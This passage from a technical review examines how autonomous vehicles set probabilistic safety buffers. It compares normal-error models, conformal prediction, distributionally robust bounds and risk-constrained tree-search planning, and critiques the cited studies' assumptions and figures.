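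Xu and colleagues ran 100 simulated encounters between two cars at a four-way intersection, with noise added to the measured positions. They compared the pipeline with a deterministic planner, which took its predictions as exact, and with a chance-constrained planner:

| | Pipeline | Deterministic | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 0% | 36% | 10% |
| Trials in which the ego vehicle reached its exit | 100% | 64% | 58% |
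| Planning cycles without a solution | 0% | 0% | 14.2% |
| Mean time to the exit in successful trials | 11.9 s | 7.7 s | 11.9 s |
| Mean computing time per cycle | 12.7 ms | 18.0 ms | 22.6 ms |

The pipeline was the safest of the three, but it took 1.9 times as long as needed at an empty intersection, compared with 1.2 times for the deterministic planner. It also had no collisions in 100 trials at a three-way intersection or in 100 trials with three other cars.

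The size of the advantage depends partly on how Xu and colleagues set up the other two planners. The deterministic planner assumed that the other car would continue straight ahead at constant speed, and almost all its collisions happened when that car turned left. The chance-constrained planner used the same predictions as the pipeline, but when it found no solution, it repeated its last feasible control input. Xu and colleagues attribute its collisions mainly to this fallback, which is a poor choice when the situation is getting worse. A planner that braked instead might have done better.

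Parts of the pipeline were then removed to measure what each contributed. With a random guess about where the other car was heading, collisions rose to 29%. Straight-line predictions led to 9%, and ignoring the uncertainty in both cars' positions led to 5%. The 5% figure is the most relevant to safety envelopes because it isolates the kind of error that a buffer covers. In all three versions, the solver still found a solution in every cycle, so feasibility doesn't ensure a safe plan. The solution can be wrong if the predictions are wrong, and a convex region doesn't ensure that the car can stop before reaching the region's edge.

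The 1% threshold also applies only to the other car's most likely option. If that car has a 50% chance of going straight and a 45% chance of turning into the ego vehicle's path, the software checks only the first option. Xu and colleagues argue that the estimated uncertainty grows when the options are similarly likely, which makes the region smaller. That helps, but it doesn't limit the total probability of a collision to 1%. One hundred trials without a collision can't confirm that limit either, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

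Xu and colleagues also tested the pipeline on small wheeled robots at a 3 m by 3 m intersection. The ego robot avoided a collision in all four scenarios they describe, including one in which the other robot zigzagged, matching none of the expected options. The software kept changing its estimate of where the other robot was heading, so the permitted region stayed small until the path was clear. The smallest clearance across the four scenarios was 9 cm. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions with no added noise, so these runs tested the method's speed and its response to strange behaviour more than its tolerance of poor sensing.

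## Envelopes that do not assume a known error distribution

The buffers calculated so far assume normally distributed errors, and this assumption matters more the smaller β is. Take the gap error in the running example, with its standard deviation of 1 m. Suppose it actually follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, scaled to the same standard deviation. The allowance that leaves a probability of β is then:

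| β | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 m | 1.56 m |
| 0.001 | 3.09 m | 4.57 m |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 m | 19.2 m |

At 5% the two curves are practically the same, but at one in a million the heavier tail needs four times the distance.

Heavy tails are likely in emergencies, when they matter most. *Variational Bayes for robust radar single object tracking* (2022) points out that emergency braking produces movements far out in the tails of the normal distribution that trackers usually assume. It replaces the usual Kalman filter with one based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. The distribution of perception errors can also have more than one peak. Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, describe cases where an obstacle could plausibly be in either of two separate places. A single ellipse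 around both places would block the free space between them, so they train a neural network to output several smaller ellipses.

Satellite navigation has the same problem with heavy tails. Engineers in that field use an overbound, a distribution that gives large errors at least as much probability as they really have. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) reports that normal overbounds are common. However, *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation* (2026) explains that a normal curve has only one scale parameter for both the ordinary errors and the tail. To cover the 19.2 m in the table, its standard deviation would have to be 4 m, which would increase the 5% allowance from 1.56 m to 6.6 m. Two-part distributions avoid much of this increase, but engineers still have to justify the tail they choose.

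### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no curve, because it uses only the ranks of past errors. For the gap, it works as follows:

1. On test drives, a reference system measures the true gap, and engineers record by how much the tracker overestimated it.
2. They sort the $n$ recorded errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the error at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$ as the bound (the brackets mean rounding up).
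4. On the road, the software subtracts this bound from every estimated gap.

With 999 recorded errors and β = 0.05, $k$ is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 1.7 m and the tracker reports a gap of 62 m, the software uses 60.3 m.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains why this works. If the next error and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the next error has the same chance of taking each of the 1,000 ranks. It stays within the bound if its rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 950/1,000, or 95%, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

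An envelope also depends on the lead car's speed. Engineers can account for gap and speed errors together by recording how far the software overestimated the margin. The value at the chosen rank is then the buffer, and it includes the effect of any covariance between the two errors. If the errors were normal, the 950th smallest of 999 recorded values would be about 4.4 m, the same as the buffer from the normal model.

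### How many errors a small β requires

A finite bound has to be one of the recorded errors, so $k$ cannot be larger than $n$. For 99.9% coverage this requires at least 999 errors, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest of them. For β = 10⁻⁶ it requires at least 999,999. With fewer errors the formula gives an infinite bound. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) notes that such a bound satisfies the guarantee but has no practical use.

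The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of errors that engineers might have collected. A vehicle uses only one set, and Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of the actual coverage from a single set. With 999 errors and a 95% target, that coverage will usually be between 93.6% and 96.3%, which is good enough for most purposes. With the same 999 errors and a 99.9% target, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. Engineers need about 3,000 errors to be 95% sure that the largest one is at least as large as 99.9% of new errors.

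A tracker that runs ten times a second produces a million errors in 28 hours, but consecutive errors are nearly identical. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore counts the whole error sequence of a run as one sample. This gives a stronger guarantee because, with the stated probability, the bound holds at every sampling time in a new run. However, β = 10⁻⁶ then requires a million runs, each with a record of the true state.

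Pasche and colleagues propose a method that needs less data. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest recorded errors and extrapolate from it. The resulting bound depends on a shape parameter that describes how heavy the tail is. If 50 of 999 gap errors exceed 1.6 m and the fitted scale is 0.5 m, the bound for β = 10⁻⁶ is 7 m with a shape parameter of 0 and 21 m with a shape parameter of 0.2. An estimate of this parameter from 50 values has a standard error of about 0.15, so the data can hardly distinguish the two cases. Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the bound, which gives a safer but longer bound. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) adds that the coverage of such bounds is only guaranteed to approach the target as the amount of data grows, and only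 under certain assumptions.

### When new errors differ from old ones

Even with plenty of data, 95% coverage is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of driving is in fog, coverage could be 98.9% in clear weather and only 60% in fog, and overall coverage would still be 95%. Pasche and colleagues note that no method can generally guarantee the stated coverage in every condition separately. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) observes that perception errors often vary with the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. It uses this variation to avoid the excessive caution of a single bound for all states.

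Using the bound can also invalidate it, because a robot that plans with a corrected obstacle map takes different routes and sees obstacles from new angles, where its detector may make different errors. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, studied this problem with a walking robot that detects chairs. To account for the new angles, they recorded how much they had to enlarge the detected boxes in each of about 400 rooms to enclose every chair from every sampled viewpoint. In 100 simulated test rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit at every level they tried, while a version that averaged over viewpoints exceeded the limit every time.

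Other drivers also react to the ego vehicle. If it leaves a larger gap, more cars may cut in, and errors recorded before the change no longer represent the new situation. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly as behaviour changes and gives conditions under which this process converges. *When Environments Shift* (2026) instead makes the conformal regions robust to differences between the calibration data and the real environment.

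Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, applied conformal prediction to 300 recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, using half for calibration and half for testing. For the trajectory a planner selected for the next four seconds, they compared the predicted clearance to other road users with the clearance that resulted. With a single predicted future, the software had to subtract 1.43 m from the predicted clearance to reach 90% coverage and 3.66 m to reach 95%. When it averaged over the worst 10% of the sampled futures instead, the corrections were 0.03 m and 0.24 m, because the prediction was already pessimistic. In the test drives, coverage was 93.3% to 96.7% for the 90% target.

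With the single predicted future, calibrating each city separately gave corrections ranging from 0.15 m in Pittsburgh to 2.70 m in Singapore. The spread is partly chance, because each city had only 50 calibration drives and the 90% bound is the fifth-largest error. The difference still illustrates the risk of calibrating in one place and driving in another. Chang and Ahmed evaluated only one planning decision per drive and don't claim a guarantee for a vehicle that replans continually.

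### Adaptive bounds

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, drops exchangeability too. The software keeps a working threshold $\beta_t$ and adjusts it after every scan:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \gamma\,(\beta - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working threshold, which lengthens the next buffer. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.00475 and each success raises it by 0.00025, so 19 successes offset one miss. Eleven misses in a row push the threshold below zero. The bound is then infinite, and the ego vehicle would have to brake as if it had no estimate.

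For any sequence of errors, the share of misses after $T$ scans satisfies

$$\left| \frac{\text{misses}}{T} - \beta \right| \le \frac{\max(\beta_1,\, 1-\beta_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}$$

where $\beta_1$ is the starting value. In the example, the right-hand side is 191/$T$. At ten scans a second, it takes 32 minutes before the share of misses is certain to be within one percentage point of 5%. For a threshold of 0.001 and an accuracy of 0.001, it takes 5.6 hours, and for an accuracy of one in a million, about 230 days.

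This guarantee is weak for a car because it covers only the average. In an hour of driving, a 5% miss rate amounts to three minutes, all of which could fall when the lead car brakes hard. With a large step size, the bound adapts quickly but swings between too long and too short. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) examines the extra prediction error from forcing the long-run rate to be right.

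The software must also find out whether each bound held. It can check a prediction of the lead car's position against the next scan, but it has no such check on the road for the error in the current gap. A smoothed estimate from later scans could substitute for the true gap, but it would contain the same systematic errors. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses recorded errors while a statistical test finds that new errors match them, and otherwise switches to an adaptive rule.

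Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, wanted a guarantee for every time step instead of an average over time. They limit the average amount by which the prediction error exceeds the margin, giving more weight to recent data. A small neural network then picks the margin to suit the situation. They convert the average into a probability by using the fact that if the average excess is at most 0.01, an excess of 1 or more has a probability of at most 1%. The robot therefore needs an additional margin of 1, in the units of its barrier function, for a 99% guarantee. They give γ = 0.99 for their experiments, but γ is the permitted probability of failure in their theorem, so taken literally this value would guarantee safety with a probability of only 1%.

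The results are therefore more useful as measurements than as a test of the guarantee. Among simulated pedestrians, the robot collided in 3.0% of runs and reached its goal in 84.8%. With a filter that ignored uncertainty, it collided in 38.8% of runs and reached its goal in 96.4%. With a fixed margin, it collided in 10.2% and reached its goal in 31.6%.

### Distributionally robust bounds

Recorded errors are only a sample, so their distribution differs somewhat from the true one. A distributionally robust method requires the probability of violation to stay below β for every distribution within a set distance of the recorded one. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

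In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) use it to plan a robot's path around fixed obstacles when the noise in the robot's motion has an unknown distribution. To check a position, their software sorts the recorded states by distance to the nearest obstacle, then moves the closest ones into the obstacle one by one until it has used up the permitted distance. The share of states that ends up inside is the exact worst-case probability of collision.

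The same check shows how much extra distance the method would require in car-following. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded margin errors and the permitted average movement is 1 cm. The total movement is then 10 m, which could move ten errors by 1 m each or one error by 10 m. To keep the worst-case probability below one in 1,000, the edge of the buffer must be roughly 10 m beyond the largest recorded errors.

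The permitted movement must be large enough that the true distribution lies within it. Gracia and colleagues calculate it from the number of samples and the full range of possible errors, which they assume is known. If margin errors in the running example are normal but never exceed four standard deviations, the largest possible error is 10.8 m. With 1,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, one of the two terms in their formula is already 1.27 m, and the buffer for β = 0.05 is about 31 m, nearly three times the largest possible error. With 100 million samples, the number they used, this term falls to 4 mm and the buffer to 4.9 m, close to the 4.4 m of the normal model. But for β = 0.001, the buffer is still 13 m, which is longer than a fixed margin of 10.8 m that would never fail.

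An envelope can instead guard against every distribution with a given mean and variance, which requires less data but more distance. For a single quantity such as the margin, the worst case requires 4.4 standard deviations for β = 0.05 and 31.6 for β = 0.001, or 11.7 m and 85 m in the running example.

Gracia and colleagues compared their planner with two methods of this kind. In 100 runs with randomly placed obstacles and normally distributed noise, their planner found a valid path 81% of the time, compared with 13% and 25% for the other two. With a different noise distribution, the figures were 76%, 3% and 9%. In one narrow passage, their planner succeeded in every run and the others in none. In simulations of the paths their planner found, 99% to 100% of trials succeeded. The paper gives the safety threshold as 0.01, which makes sense only as the permitted probability of failure at each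 time step. Planning took 15 s on average with random obstacles and up to 84 s in the narrowest passage, which is far too long for a car in traffic, although the software can prepare its model of the noise in advance.

### The November 2026 cruise-control study

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* combines a conformal bound with a barrier function, an inequality that limits how fast a vehicle's safety margin may shrink. The uncertain quantity is the lead car's next acceleration. The controller receives the exact gap and both cars' exact speeds, so the study doesn't cover the estimation errors that other buffers address.

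Its safety requirement covers a number of time steps, $H$. A vehicle that starts in a safe state is ε-safe over this horizon if

$$P(\text{safe at every one of the next } H \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

In the test, ε was 0.2 and $H$ was 10. With steps of 0.01 s, the controller therefore had to keep the vehicle safe for a tenth of a second with a probability of 80%. The safety function is

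$$h = 2\,(\text{gap} - 20) + v_f - v_r$$

in metres and metres per second. It is zero when both cars have the same speed and are 20 m apart.

The calibration begins by dividing the risk between steps. If each step may fail with probability δ, ten steps in a row succeed with probability $(1-\delta)^{10}$, and setting this to 0.8 gives δ = 2.2%. Ordinary conformal prediction would rank 10,000 recorded accelerations and take the 220th-hardest braking as the bound. But that gives the right coverage only on average over many datasets, while the controller keeps using the same one. The researchers wanted at least 85% confidence that their particular dataset was good enough. They used Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, and raised the level by

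$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.015)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} = 0.0145$$

Dividing the permitted 15% doubt equally among ten steps gives 0.015 per step. The level rises from 97.8% to 99.2%, which corresponds to about the 75th-hardest braking event.

This bound, $q$, is used to compute an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration. At the edge of the safe region ($h = 0$), with both cars at the same speed, the limit is $-q$, so the ego vehicle must brake at least as hard as the hardest lead-car braking the bound allows for. The limit is stricter if the ego vehicle is faster than the lead car and looser if $h > 0$. A filter lowers the planned acceleration to the limit if it is too high and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

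The researchers simulated 10,000 trials of 10 s each. Both cars started at 20 m/s and 20 m apart, on the edge of the safety envelope, and the ego vehicle's target speed was 30 m/s, so the filter had to intervene constantly. They drew a new acceleration for the lead car every 0.01 s from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, and cut it off at −8 m/s². Each trial had its own calibration data. A trial passed if at least 80% of the ten-step periods that began safely stayed safe.

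| Bound | Average value of $q$ | Trials that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 1.56 m/s² | 52.23% |
| With the confidence correction | 2.10 m/s² | 99.97% |
| Worst case | 8 m/s² | no figure given |

The ordinary bound failed in almost half the trials because roughly half of all datasets give slightly too little coverage. The correction reduced the permitted acceleration by 0.54 m/s² and raised the pass rate far above the required 85%, so it was stricter than necessary. The corrected bound still allowed 5.90 m/s² more than the worst-case bound. At the edge of the safe region, the worst-case rule would require braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 2.9 m/s².

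The correction needs a lot of data. These settings require at least 4,300 recorded accelerations, and ε = 0.001 over ten steps requires about 210 million. The larger problem is the assumption that each acceleration is independent of the previous one. In the simulation, a burst of braking at 8 m/s² usually lasts 0.01 s and slows the lead car by 0.08 m/s. A real driver who brakes at 5 m/s² for two seconds would exceed the bound 200 times in a row. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't directly cover such dependence over time, or a change in how lead cars behave.

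### Comparing the methods

The table compares how large a buffer each method requires in the running example if the margin errors really are normal with a standard deviation of 2.69 m.

| Method | Assumption | Data | Buffer at β = 0.05 | Buffer at β = 0.001 | What stays below β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | normal errors with known spread | enough to estimate the spread | 4.4 m | 8.3 m | probability at one instant |
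| Conformal | exchangeable errors | 999 errors | about 4.4 m | about 8.7 m | probability averaged over datasets and conditions |
| Conformal with Hoeffding correction, 95% confidence | independent errors from one distribution | 10,000 errors | 4.8 m | none below 1.5 million errors | probability for the dataset in use |
| Adaptive conformal | none about the errors | feedback after every scan | varies | varies | long-run share of misses, approximately |
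| Known mean and variance | both are correct | enough to estimate both | 11.7 m | 85 m | probability for every such distribution |
| Wasserstein, 99.9% confidence | independent errors with a known range | 100 million errors | at least 4.9 m | at least 13 m | probability for every distribution near the data |

The figure of 1.5 million errors comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for such a small β. With the exact distribution of coverage, the 3,000 errors calculated earlier are enough for the same confidence.

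At β = 0.05, conformal prediction offers the best trade-off because it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution and adds almost nothing to the buffer. At β = 10⁻⁶, it needs at least a million independent drives, each with a reference measurement of the true gap. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each made ten such drives a day would take 100 days to collect them. Any update to the perception software could change the errors, and the fleet would then have to collect new data.

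## Limiting violations over driving time

The buffers calculated so far limit the probability of a violation at one instant or over a short run of time steps. The number of violations in an hour also depends on how often the vehicle drives at the edge of its envelope and how long each error lasts.

### From instants to hours

Suppose the ego vehicle makes ten decisions a second and always stays exactly at the edge of its envelope, with a per-instant β of 0.001. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the expected number of violating instants is 36, or 3.6 seconds in total. This total is the same whether or not the errors are related, but the number of separate violations depends on how long each error lasts. If every error disappears before the next decision, there are about 36 violations an hour. If each error lasts five seconds, it covers 50 decisions, so there are about 0.7 violations an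 hour, or one every 83 minutes.

When a lead car brakes suddenly, the risk depends mainly on the total time the ego vehicle spends in violation. If the lead car brakes as hard as the envelope assumes once every 100 hours, at a moment unrelated to the estimation errors, the ego vehicle is in violation at that moment with a probability of 0.001. Hard braking then coincides with a violation once in 100,000 hours on average, whether there are 36 short violations an hour or 0.7 long ones.

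The consequences of an error depend on how long it lasts. The lead car in the running example takes 2.5 s to stop from 20 m/s when braking at 8 m/s². An error lasting 0.1 s is over before the ego vehicle's half-second response time ends. An error lasting 5 s can continue until the lead car has stopped, and the software may classify the gap as safe throughout.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) studied this effect with missed detections in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated car approached a slower vehicle and followed it to a red light, while the lead vehicle dropped out of the object list at random. They varied the share of time it was missing and the average length of each gap, up to 10 s. They point out that losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error. A car that is missing 10%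 of the time could disappear for a tenth of a second every second, which a planner can usually handle, or for ten seconds in every hundred.

Perception tests usually count errors in single frames, so engineers need a way to relate these to errors across a sequence of frames. *The missing link* (2021) includes this step in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). In its example, the software misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several consecutive frames, which gives a wrong speed estimate and leads to a dangerous left turn. The safety case requires an explicit formula that bounds the probability of such a sequence from the error probabilities of the individual frames.

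In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate collisions per hour by multiplying the hourly rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision. They count a distance error as relevant if the perceived gap is longer than the RSS distance but the real gap is shorter, which is an undetected envelope violation. Using recorded traffic on German motorways, they conclude that a vehicle needs an error rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour to drive a million hours between collisions. They put the human average at one severe accident per 100,000 hours.

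That result applies to vehicles the software misses completely, because Oboril and colleagues considered distance and speed errors negligible by comparison. Their multiplication also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. If hard braking causes tracking errors, the true collision rate is higher than they calculated.

### Bernhard and Knoll's limit

A planner can limit the share of driving time it expects to spend in violation, rather than setting a limit for each instant. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2021) presents such a planner for dense traffic. The planner accounts for uncertainty about what other drivers will do, but it takes the other cars' present positions and speeds as exact. Its β therefore does not cover the estimation errors that the 2022 envelope was designed for.

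Their motivation is that a vehicle that may never violate its envelope can get stuck. In their settings for entering a freeway, all cars drive at 40 km/h and brake at up to 5 m/s². The ego vehicle responds after 0.5 s, so it needs 5.6 m to the car in front. The driver behind responds after 1 s, so that car needs 11.1 m to the ego vehicle. Including the ego vehicle's 4 m length, the gap in the traffic has to be about 21 m. Many gaps in dense traffic are shorter, but human drivers merge into them anyway and then let the distances grow again.

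Limiting the probability of a collision directly would be impractical. Bernhard and Knoll put this probability at about 10⁻⁷ for human drivers. A planner that simulates 20,000 possible futures for each decision would simulate a collision about once in 500 decisions, which is too rare to estimate the probability. The same number of samples is easily enough to measure a violation that takes up a tenth of the time.

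They define the violation risk of a plan as the expected share of time in violation and require it to be at most β:

$$\rho = E\left[\frac{\text{time in violation}}{\text{total time}}\right] \le \beta$$

The expectation runs over the possible futures, which depend on the ego vehicle's plan and on how other drivers react to it. Bernhard and Knoll illustrate the calculation with four futures:

| Future | Probability | Time steps | Steps in violation | Contribution to the risk |
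|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10 |
| 4, ends in a collision | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 |

The violation risk is 0.35, so the plan would pass with β = 0.4 and fail with β = 0.2. The same formula gives a collision risk of 0.05, because the vehicle spends one of the two steps in future 4 in a collision. Bernhard and Knoll require the collision risk to be close to zero, so the plan fails whatever the value of β.

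The collision requirement also distinguishes between plans with the same violation risk. In Bernhard's example, a vehicle can turn across the path of an oncoming car either well ahead of it or just in front of it. Both turns spend half the time in violation, so both have a violation risk of 0.5, which does not depend on how far inside the envelope the vehicle is.

A risk of 0.35 can also describe both a vehicle that is slightly too close for about a third of every merge and one that is too close for the whole of one merge in three.

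### How the planner works

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences by simulating many futures and concentrating on the promising ones. It predicts other drivers using 16 driver types, which differ in the time gap they prefer to keep to the car in front. Each type covers a 0.25 s interval between 0 and 4 s. For every nearby car, the planner keeps a probability for each type and updates it from the car's observed acceleration.

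Each iteration of the search has four steps:

1. The planner draws a type for every nearby car according to these probabilities.
2. It simulates up to ten decisions. The intervals between them grow from 0.2 s to 2 s, so the simulation reaches 11 s ahead.
3. For each ego action along the way, it updates three separate running averages: the reward for reaching the goal, the share of time in violation and the share of time in collision.
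4. It adjusts two multipliers, which determine how heavily the two risks count against an action.

During the simulation, the other cars sometimes try a new action that fits their type and otherwise repeat the earlier action that was worst for the ego vehicle. This helps the search find dangerous futures with fewer samples and should make the risk estimates pessimistic.

The planner scores an action by subtracting the weighted risks from the reward:

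$$\text{score} = \text{reward} - \lambda_{\text{env}}\,\rho_{\text{env}} - \lambda_{\text{col}}\,\rho_{\text{col}}$$

If the violation risk of the currently preferred action is above β, the multiplier $\lambda_{\text{env}}$ rises, which increases the penalty on risky actions. If the risk is below β, the multiplier falls. The adjustments become smaller as the search goes on.

An invented example shows why the final choice may be random. Suppose the limit β is 0.2 and the ego vehicle can merge now, with a reward of 0.6 and a violation risk of 0.5, or wait, with a reward of 0.3 and a violation risk of 0.1. Neither action risks a collision. With $\lambda_{\text{env}}$ = 0.75, both score 0.225. Always merging would exceed the limit, and always waiting would use only half of it. The planner merges with probability 25% and waits with probability 75%, which gives an average violation risk of 0.2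 and a higher average reward than always waiting.

Bernhard concedes that random choices make it harder to argue that a vehicle is safe, but points out that human drivers also vary their behaviour and may resolve crowded situations that way.

### Results in dense traffic

Bernhard and Knoll tested the planner in two simulated scenarios, where the ego vehicle had to either enter an occupied freeway lane or turn left from a side road across two occupied lanes. The other cars started 15 to 30 m apart, drove at 30 to 50 km/h, and varied their driving style from moment to moment. For each value of β from 0.1 to 1, they ran 100 scenarios per planner, with 20,000 search iterations per decision and a limit of 6 s to complete the manoeuvre. They counted a collision if another car came within 0.5 m of the ego vehicle.

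When entering the freeway, the ego vehicle spent close to the permitted share of time in violation when β was below 0.8. At 0.8 and above, the observed share fell. Bernhard and Knoll suspect that taking more risk at the start made the rest of the manoeuvre safer. In the left turn, the observed share didn't track the limit. With a low β, the vehicle did not enter the intersection, so it spent less time in violation than permitted.

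Collisions began at β = 0.6. A version of the planner that knew exactly how the other drivers would behave had none, so Bernhard and Knoll attribute the collisions to wrong predictions. The more time a vehicle may spend in violation, the more its safety depends on predicting other drivers correctly.

The other planners in the comparison used a single reward that included a penalty for violations. Their observed share of violations showed no clear relation to β. Two of them, which did not learn about individual drivers during the encounter, completed far fewer than a quarter of the scenarios.

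For the dissertation, Bernhard repeated the experiment with a revised planner. In the freeway scenario, the cars now started 15 to 25 m apart. The results were less favourable:

| | Bernhard and Knoll | Bernhard's repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share matches β when entering the freeway | below 0.8 | up to 0.2 |
| Collisions appear from | β = 0.6 | β = 0.2 |
| Highest β suggested for entering the freeway | 0.4 | 0.1 |

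In the repetition, even the version that knew the other drivers' behaviour collided in the left turn once β reached 0.2, so wrong predictions cannot explain all the collisions. Some individual runs also exceeded the limit when the average met it. The definition allows this because it limits only the expected share, so a passenger on a particular trip has no assurance that the share will stay below β.

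The value of β changed how the vehicle drove. With β at 0.1, the vehicle approached the freeway lane slowly and drove straight for a moment just before the line, much as a human driver might to signal a wish to merge. It made the left turn in two stages, first edging into the nearer lane until the cars there braked, then waiting for a gap in the other lane. With β at 0.6, it cut in directly in front of another car on the freeway and took an oncoming car's right of way in the left turn.

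The search is slow because each random choice requires solving a small optimisation problem, which takes more than 200 µs. The planner solves at least one per iteration, so over 20,000 iterations these problems alone take more than 4 s, whereas Bernhard wants a new plan within 200 ms. Combining 64 separate searches of 200 ms each restored the success rate for entering the freeway. At β = 0.1 there were no collisions, although the share of violations in the left turn was slightly above the limit. Bernhard ran these searches one after another, so the test did not show that a car's computer could run them all at once.

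### How often human drivers violate an envelope

Bernhard and Knoll compare their suggested limit of 0.4 with human drivers, who they say violate a safety envelope 10% to 40% of the time when changing lanes. The two studies they cite do not support that range.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checked recorded traffic where lanes merge. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in the German recording and about 4% in the Chinese one. Roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind, but that is a share of lane changes, not of driving time.

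The other is *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Zahn and Althoff. It classified 39.83% of 556 lane changes on US Highway 101 during the morning rush hour as safe, assuming a human reaction time of 1 s. About 60% were therefore unsafe, and the upper end of the 10–40% range may come from mistaking the safe share for the unsafe share. The figure also counts lane changes rather than driving time, and a lane change can be unsafe because of a momentary violation.

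The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. With a self-driving car's reaction time of 0.3 s, 54.9% of the same lane changes would have been safe. Pek, Zahn and Althoff also assumed that the car behind would accelerate as hard as it could during the lane change, which drivers seldom do.

Bernhard's dissertation reports the two studies correctly and uses 4% to 8% of driving time as the figure for human drivers, which is close to its recommended limit of 0.1. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) instead measures how much of a three-second following distance drivers keep. In driving data recorded in the USA, drivers fell short of this distance by around 10% on average. Unlike β and the 4% to 8% figure, this measure reflects the size of the shortfall.

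A vehicle that spent the same share of time in violation as human drivers might not be as safe as they are, because a person who follows too closely may be watching the brake lights three cars ahead. Bernhard proposes to calculate the collision probability of a manoeuvre by multiplying β by the probability that a violation leads to a collision. With β = 0.1 and an assumed one collision per 1,000 violations, this gives 10⁻⁴ per lane change.

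That calculation treats the share of time spent in violation as the probability that a lane change contains a violation. The result is right if one lane change in ten is in violation from start to finish. But if every lane change is in violation for a tenth of its duration, the collision probability is 10⁻³. The share of time is 10% in both cases, so the calculation also needs the number and length of the violations.

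### When the present is uncertain too

All the futures in Bernhard and Knoll's search start from the same present state. If the positions and speeds are only estimates, the planner has to average over possible present states as well as possible futures. Bernhard suggests drawing a present state, along with the driver types, at the start of each iteration. In the car-following case, one future might begin with the lead car 60.8 m ahead at 18.9 m/s, and the next with it 63.1 m ahead at 20.6 m/s.

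In the earlier case, both cars hold their speed for one second. If their states are known exactly, the ego vehicle is never in violation and the risk is zero. With the estimation errors, the probability of violation rises from 0.7% to 33% over that second and averages about 12%. The plan would therefore exceed a limit of 0.1 on the share of time in violation, but a planner that treated its estimates as exact would calculate zero risk.

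New measurements will also arrive while the vehicle carries out its plan. A full solution would plan with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible states, and predict how later observations will change them. It could then slow the vehicle for a second to get a better speed estimate and make a later merge safer. Bernhard's planner uses a common shortcut that treats the uncertainty as if it will disappear after the next action, so it doesn't account for the benefit of gathering information.

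Positions and speeds are continuous, which makes belief planning harder. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, note that earlier planners that work under a cost limit while the vehicle is operating handled only discrete actions and observations. Their planner also adjusts multipliers during a tree search, but it adds actions and observations to the tree gradually because it cannot try every possible one.

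### A budget and a filter

A filter that keeps the probability of violation below β at every instant also keeps the expected share of time in violation below β. A limit on the share of time alone lets the planner exceed β at some instants if the risk is low enough at others. In the one-second plan above, a limit of 0.2 on the share of time would permit the final 33% risk because the risk at the start is low.

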